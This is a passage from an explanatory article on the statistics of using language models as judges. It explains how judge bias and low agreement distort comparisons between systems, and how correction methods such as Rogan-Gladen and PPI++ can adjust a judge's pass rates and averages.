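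| Task | Average error, non-experts | Average error, GPT-4.1 | Difference after adjusting for individual graders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 0.132 | 0.095 | 0.030 (significant) |
| Biology | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.015 (not significant) |

(The errors are on a common scale, where 0 is a perfect match with the experts.)

The adjusted biology figure seems to compare GPT-4.1 with one non-expert, whose error was about 0.137, rather than with the average of the three. GPT-4.1 therefore did clearly better than the average non-expert but may have been little better than the best one.

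Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost over a thousand times less, and recommend using models to replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations. That seems reasonable for tasks like these. Using experts as the standard also avoids rewarding a model for copying non-experts' mistakes. But the study had only six human graders, and it measured each person's error separately. Averaging three people's scores would probably have reduced the error. Dev and colleagues call the human comparison a small pilot and advise checking a model against experts before relying on it.

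In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Ehud Reiter, who studies text generation, says he thinks models can replace most ratings by crowdworkers and students, whose opinions may not match those of the people who will use the system. He makes an exception when experts or representative users rate subtle qualities such as safety.

Reiter expects models to replace only some of the work in which experts mark individual errors in a text. For example, lawyers in one study found many problems in legal texts written by AI, and Reiter doubts a model could have detected them. This is the part of Reiter's view most likely to be out of date, because it was a judgment made in 2024 without a direct test, and models have improved a great deal since.

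Better models don't affect Reiter's last category, which is measuring what happens when people use a system. Reiter's group ran a randomised trial of a system meant to help people stop smoking and found that it didn't work. Neither a model nor a person could have established that by rating the system's texts.

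## From single scores to comparisons between systems

Most people who use a judge want to know which of two systems writes better, not how well any single text scores, so they compare average scores over hundreds or thousands of texts. A judge with an alpha of 0.43 can still do this well because random errors average out, but averaging doesn't remove a bias towards one of the systems.

### Noise and bias in an average

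Suppose system A is slightly better than system B, and the judge's scores for A average 0.1 standard deviations higher. With *n* texts from each system, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

Now suppose the judge also has a bias towards B's style that adds 0.15 standard deviations to all of B's scores. The expected difference becomes 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, however many texts it scores. The chance that A gets the higher average is then:

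| Texts per system | Standard error | A ahead, no bias | A ahead, with the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.14 | 76% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.06 | 94% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 6% |

Without the bias, 2,000 texts are enough to tell which system is better, but with it, more texts only make the wrong answer look more certain. At 10,000 texts per system, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.08 to −0.02, which looks like solid evidence that B is better.

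Even without bias, low agreement makes comparisons between systems less precise. If a system affects the judge's score only through the score a person would give, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations on the person's scale shrinks to 0.043 on the scale of a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.43 with the person's. The judge then needs 1/0.43² = 5.4 times as many texts to compare the systems as precisely as the person, which is usually still cheaper than human rating.

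Giving both systems the same questions also helps, because a hard question lowers both scores and the effect cancels in the difference between them. If the two scores for a question correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the average difference over 100 questions falls from 0.14 to 0.10.

Published averages rarely come with a standard error, but a reader can often estimate one. Zheng and colleagues report the average scores GPT-4 gave on MT-Bench, on a ten-point scale, for 160 answers per model. GPT-4 got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94, LLaMA-7B got 2.74 and the larger LLaMA-13B got 2.61. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.22. The 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is far too large to be noise, although GPT-4 was scoring its own answers. The 0.13-point gap between the LLaMA models is smaller than the standard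 error, so it isn't evidence that the smaller model is better.

### The gap between the systems

On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for the most closely matched pairs of chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

Much of that rise would happen with any judge. Suppose one chatbot is so much better that a person and the judge each prefer its answer 95% of the time. Even if their exceptions are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the comparisons. For two equally good chatbots, the same calculation gives 50%.

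So the rise shows that GPT-4 can identify the better chatbot when the gap is large, but not that it judges individual answers better when the chatbots are further apart. For the closest pairs, 70% agreement is about 0.40 after correcting for chance, or (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, which is in the range of the alphas discussed earlier.

GPT-4's agreement with the experts on SummEval was weaker for the closest pairs of systems, so a high rank correlation depends partly on which systems the researchers chose. If the systems range from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, a high correlation is weak evidence that the judge can tell which of two current models of similar quality is better.

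### Alpha and tau in studies of search systems

The most direct comparisons of item-level agreement with system rankings come from research on search engines. In these studies, a rater judges how relevant a text is to a query, and a system scores well if it puts relevant texts near the top of its search results. The systems find texts rather than write them, so the findings may not fully apply to generated text.

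In *DepreSym*, Pérez and Parapar (2023) used sentences written by Reddit users. A sentence counted as relevant to a symptom of depression only if it was on topic and described the writer's own state. "Low electrolytes can cause a person to feel low on energy" fails the second condition. A psychologist, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher labelled 21,580 sentences for 21 symptoms, and GPT-4 (the version isn't specified) labelled the same sentences.

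Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for the three people and 0.56 with GPT-4 added. The second figure still partly measures agreement among the people, because only three of the six pairs of raters include GPT-4. GPT-4's average alpha with one person was therefore probably about 0.52, which is consistent with the Cohen's kappas of 0.52 to 0.54 between GPT-4 and each person.

GPT-4 also marked 33% of the sentences as relevant, while the three people unanimously marked only 11% as relevant. Even so, when Pérez and Parapar ranked 37 search systems by GPT-4's labels and by the official ones, tau between the two rankings was 0.86. This means the rankings disagreed on the order of about 47 of the 666 pairs of systems.

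Rankings based on a single person's labels had taus of 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison favours the human raters because each of them helped to make the official labels, which come from the sentences on which all three agreed. GPT-4's value falls to 0.81 on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so GPT-4 is a little less useful for choosing among the best systems.

A larger comparison comes from Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, who collected 42 sets of model-made labels from eight teams. Each set rates the same 4,423 pairs of a query and a passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They compared the labels with human ones, then used both to rank the systems from a 2023 search contest. Alpha ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, but tau only from 0.83 to 0.95. Here are five of the sets, where the average human label is 0.90:

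| Source of the labels | Alpha | Tau | Average label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4-32k with a prompt from earlier research | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on labels from earlier contests | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B scoring four criteria separately | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| FLAN-T5-large checking whether the passage answers ten questions | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

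The GPT-4o labels in the first row have the highest alpha of all 42 sets but rank the systems worse than most of the others. The judges in the third and fourth rows have the two highest taus. One was far too strict and the other far too generous, which lowered their alpha but hardly affected the order of the systems.

Across all 42 sets, the Pearson correlation between alpha and tau is about 0.36. That comes almost entirely from the four sets with the lowest alphas. Without them, the correlation is about −0.2. In this contest, then, a very low alpha was a warning sign, but above about 0.28 a higher alpha didn't mean a better ranking. (Some of the sets come from nearly identical prompts, so these aren't 42 independent tests.)

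The task may also have been fairly easy, since even labels with an alpha of 0.10 put over 90% of the pairs of systems in the right order.

There are two reasons to expect worse results for generated text than for search. First, when two search systems find the same passage, it gets the same label for both, so any error in the label partly cancels, but two chatbots almost never write the same answer. Second, chatbots write their answers while search systems only find existing passages, so a judge has more opportunity to favour one chatbot's style.

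A judge can still be biased towards one search system. Rahmani and colleagues cite an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz built a system that selected its results with much the same method as the judge. The system consistently did better on the judge's labels than on human ones.

### Good rankings from inaccurate scores

In a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested judges on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Thirteen judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and two simple text-matching rules, used reference answers to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly on this task, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the judges.

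GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.87, compared with 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. Yet the rule and Mistral 7B ranked the nine models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. Their rankings had rhos of 0.99 and 0.98, respectively, with the human ranking. With nine models, swapping two neighbours is enough to lower rho from 1 to 0.98.

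Mistral 7B could do this because its errors were similar for every model. Thakur and colleagues estimate that it gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and that in the remaining cases it says "correct" 87% of the time whatever the answer. If that holds for every model, then

judge's score = 0.70 × true score + 0.30 × 0.87

A model that gets 60% of its answers right would score about 68%, and one that gets 80% right would score about 82%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

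Gemma 2B's errors were less regular. It scored some models much higher than human raters did and others much lower, so no single formula can correct its scores.

High agreement didn't guarantee accurate scores either. Even the best judges sometimes gave a model a score 5 points away from the human one, and some judges with over 90% agreement were more than 10 points away. Errors of this size matter little for ranking models that are far apart, but they matter a lot for reporting the score itself or comparing two models that are 3 points apart.

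The evidence that judges rank systems well is weaker than the high rhos suggest, because the judges ranked only nine models, from base versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. The questions also had short reference answers, so the results don't show that a judge with a pi of 0.65 can rank systems on an open-ended task such as writing essays.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from its pass rate to the true one. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Then

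true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 70% of a system's answers, the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If 60 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 54 of those and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 70, matching the observed 70%.

The size and direction of the error depend on the system. This judge's pass rate is too high for any system with a true rate below 80%, and too low for any system above that.

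Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for two sources of error, because the researcher estimates the observed rate from one sample of answers and the judge's error rates from a second, human-labelled sample.

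The second source is usually the larger one. In the example, suppose the judge marks 2,000 answers and people label 100 good and 100 bad ones to measure its error rates:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 70% | 68% to 72% |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 49% to 71% |
| 200 human labels on a random sample, no judge | 60% | 53% to 67% |

(These intervals use the simple large-sample formula, without the adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.)

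The raw interval is narrow and misses the true value. The corrected interval contains the true value but is wider than the one from 200 human labels alone, so using the judge made the estimate less precise. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 here, so it doubles every error in the numerator.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can mark as many answers as needed. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. In that case, this threshold corresponds to an alpha of about 0.71.

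They also tested seven recent judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none of them met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. An Arena vote is one user's opinion, so no judge could match the votes very closely. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini met the condition.

The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, it brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could separate only models whose win rates were far apart.

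*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also suggests a way to narrow the interval. The researcher first labels about ten answers of each kind, roughly estimates the two error rates, and then labels more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

### Correcting an average

For scores on a scale, the simplest correction is the one described earlier for a generous judge, which removes its average error on a human-rated sample:

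corrected average = judge's average on all texts + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled texts

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few trusted labels with many of a model's predictions. It also works for pass rates if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides figures that illustrate the method. GPT-4 scored machine-written answers about the likely effects of news events from 1 to 5, and one of the researchers also scored 120 of them. Rho between the two sets of scores was 0.744. The researcher's average was 4.15 and GPT-4's was 4.34, a gap of −0.19. If GPT-4's average over all the answers were 4.40, adding this gap would give a corrected average of 4.21.

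Peng and colleagues report only the combined gap for the 120 answers, half from Mistral 7B and half from GPT-4 itself, so the gap for GPT-4's own answers could be larger. Subtracting 0.19 also wouldn't correct their main results, because those are the share of answers that get a 5, not averages.

The method corrects for a bias whatever its cause, while AlpacaEval's length correction removes only an effect that the researchers already suspected. However, the labelled texts must resemble the rest. For example, if 40% of the labelled answers are good, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 60% of them, so the average gap is −20 points. If 80% of the new answers are good, the judge passes 80%, and the correction wrongly lowers this to 60%.

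The Rogan and Gladen formula is correct in this case because it depends only on the judge's two error rates, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Labelling a random sample of the texts under evaluation avoids the problem with either method.

### How much the judge's scores are worth

If people have to label a sample anyway, a researcher could use the average of those labels without the judge. The judge is worth including only if it makes the estimate more precise.

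Basic prediction-powered inference can make it less precise. If human and judge scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.43, the gaps between them vary slightly more than the human scores do. A later version called PPI++ fixes this with a weight, *w*:

estimate = human average on the labelled texts + *w* × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the labelled texts)

The second term adjusts for luck in the choice of sample. If the judge scores the labelled texts higher than the rest, the labelled texts are probably better than average, so their average human score is probably a little too high. Setting *w* = 1 gives the basic method, while *w* = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. When the human and judge scores have the same spread and the judge has scored a very large number of texts, the best weight is the correlation between the two sets of scores, *r*.

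With that weight, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by 1/(1 − *r*²). This table shows how many ordinary human labels would give the same precision as 100 labels combined with a judge. It assumes pass/fail scores, with passes and fails equally common and the judge equally likely to make either kind of error:

| Correlation between judge and person | Rogan and Gladen correction | Basic prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
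| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.43 | 23 | 88 | 123 |
| 0.60 | 56 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.70 | 96 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.80 | 178 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.90 | 426 | 500 | 526 |

At a correlation of 0.43, adding the judge's scores to 100 human labels gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 123 human labels, which saves about 18% of the labelling. At a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent is 526 labels. The Rogan and Gladen correction does so badly at the top of the table because it uses the labelled sample only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the sample's own pass rate.

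A moderate correlation is therefore much less useful here than in the first example, where there was no bias and 2,000 texts were enough to separate two similar systems. When a researcher has to measure and remove a bias, precision depends mostly on the number of human labels, and extra judge scores soon stop helping.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that these savings are limited for the newest models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, which is the saving that a correlation of 0.71 gives in the formula above. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

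This is a serious limit for GPT-4 judges, since most models people would want to evaluate in 2026 are stronger than GPT-4. Giving the judge a good reference answer may remove this limit.

### Separate corrections for each system

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct every system's score saves labels, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. With shared error rates, the Rogan and Gladen correction divides the gap between any two pass rates by the same number, so the systems stay in the same order.

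Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go, with a test in which the true accuracies were known. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge was Mistral Large, not a GPT-4 model. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
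| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the interval for the gap excluded the true value by a wide margin. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen. The shared correction divided the raw gap by about 0.38, so the gap in favor of the wrong model more than doubled.

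Separate Rogan and Gladen corrections avoided a confident error, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better system but overestimated its lead, and the interval missed the true value. Doubling the number of labels gave almost the same estimate, 14.2 points. An unlucky set of labelled questions may have caused the overestimate, since PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is this poor.

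On maths questions, where the two models performed almost equally well, the judge's error rates for them were more similar. The raw scores and the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead. PPI++ estimated a difference close to zero, with an interval that contained the true difference.

Separate corrections need many labels when the systems are close. For systems A and B, if the judge's scores correlate with a person's at 0.43, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 0.15 with 100 labelled texts from each system, which is as large as the bias itself. Measuring the bias to within 0.15 takes about 390 labelled texts per system, or about 70 if the correlation is 0.9.

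With 390 human ratings per system, a researcher could compare A and B from those ratings alone, with a standard error of 0.072. Adding the judge would lower the standard error only to about 0.065. A judge with moderate agreement therefore saves very little human work if its bias might be as large as the gap between two systems.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. That could help when a judge is reliable on only some kinds of answer.

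Lee and colleagues and Fiedler both advise against reporting a raw judge score as if it were the true value. Combining their advice, a study that uses a judge to compare systems should report:

- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many texts people labelled, and whether each system has its own labelled sample
- a confidence interval that allows for the choice of both the scored texts and the labelled ones
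- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals

A shared correction isn't defensible if the judge's error rates clearly differ between systems, and similar error rates don't prove that the correction is safe, as with the maths questions. When the judge is close to guessing on one system's answers, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction method that gives the most favourable result.
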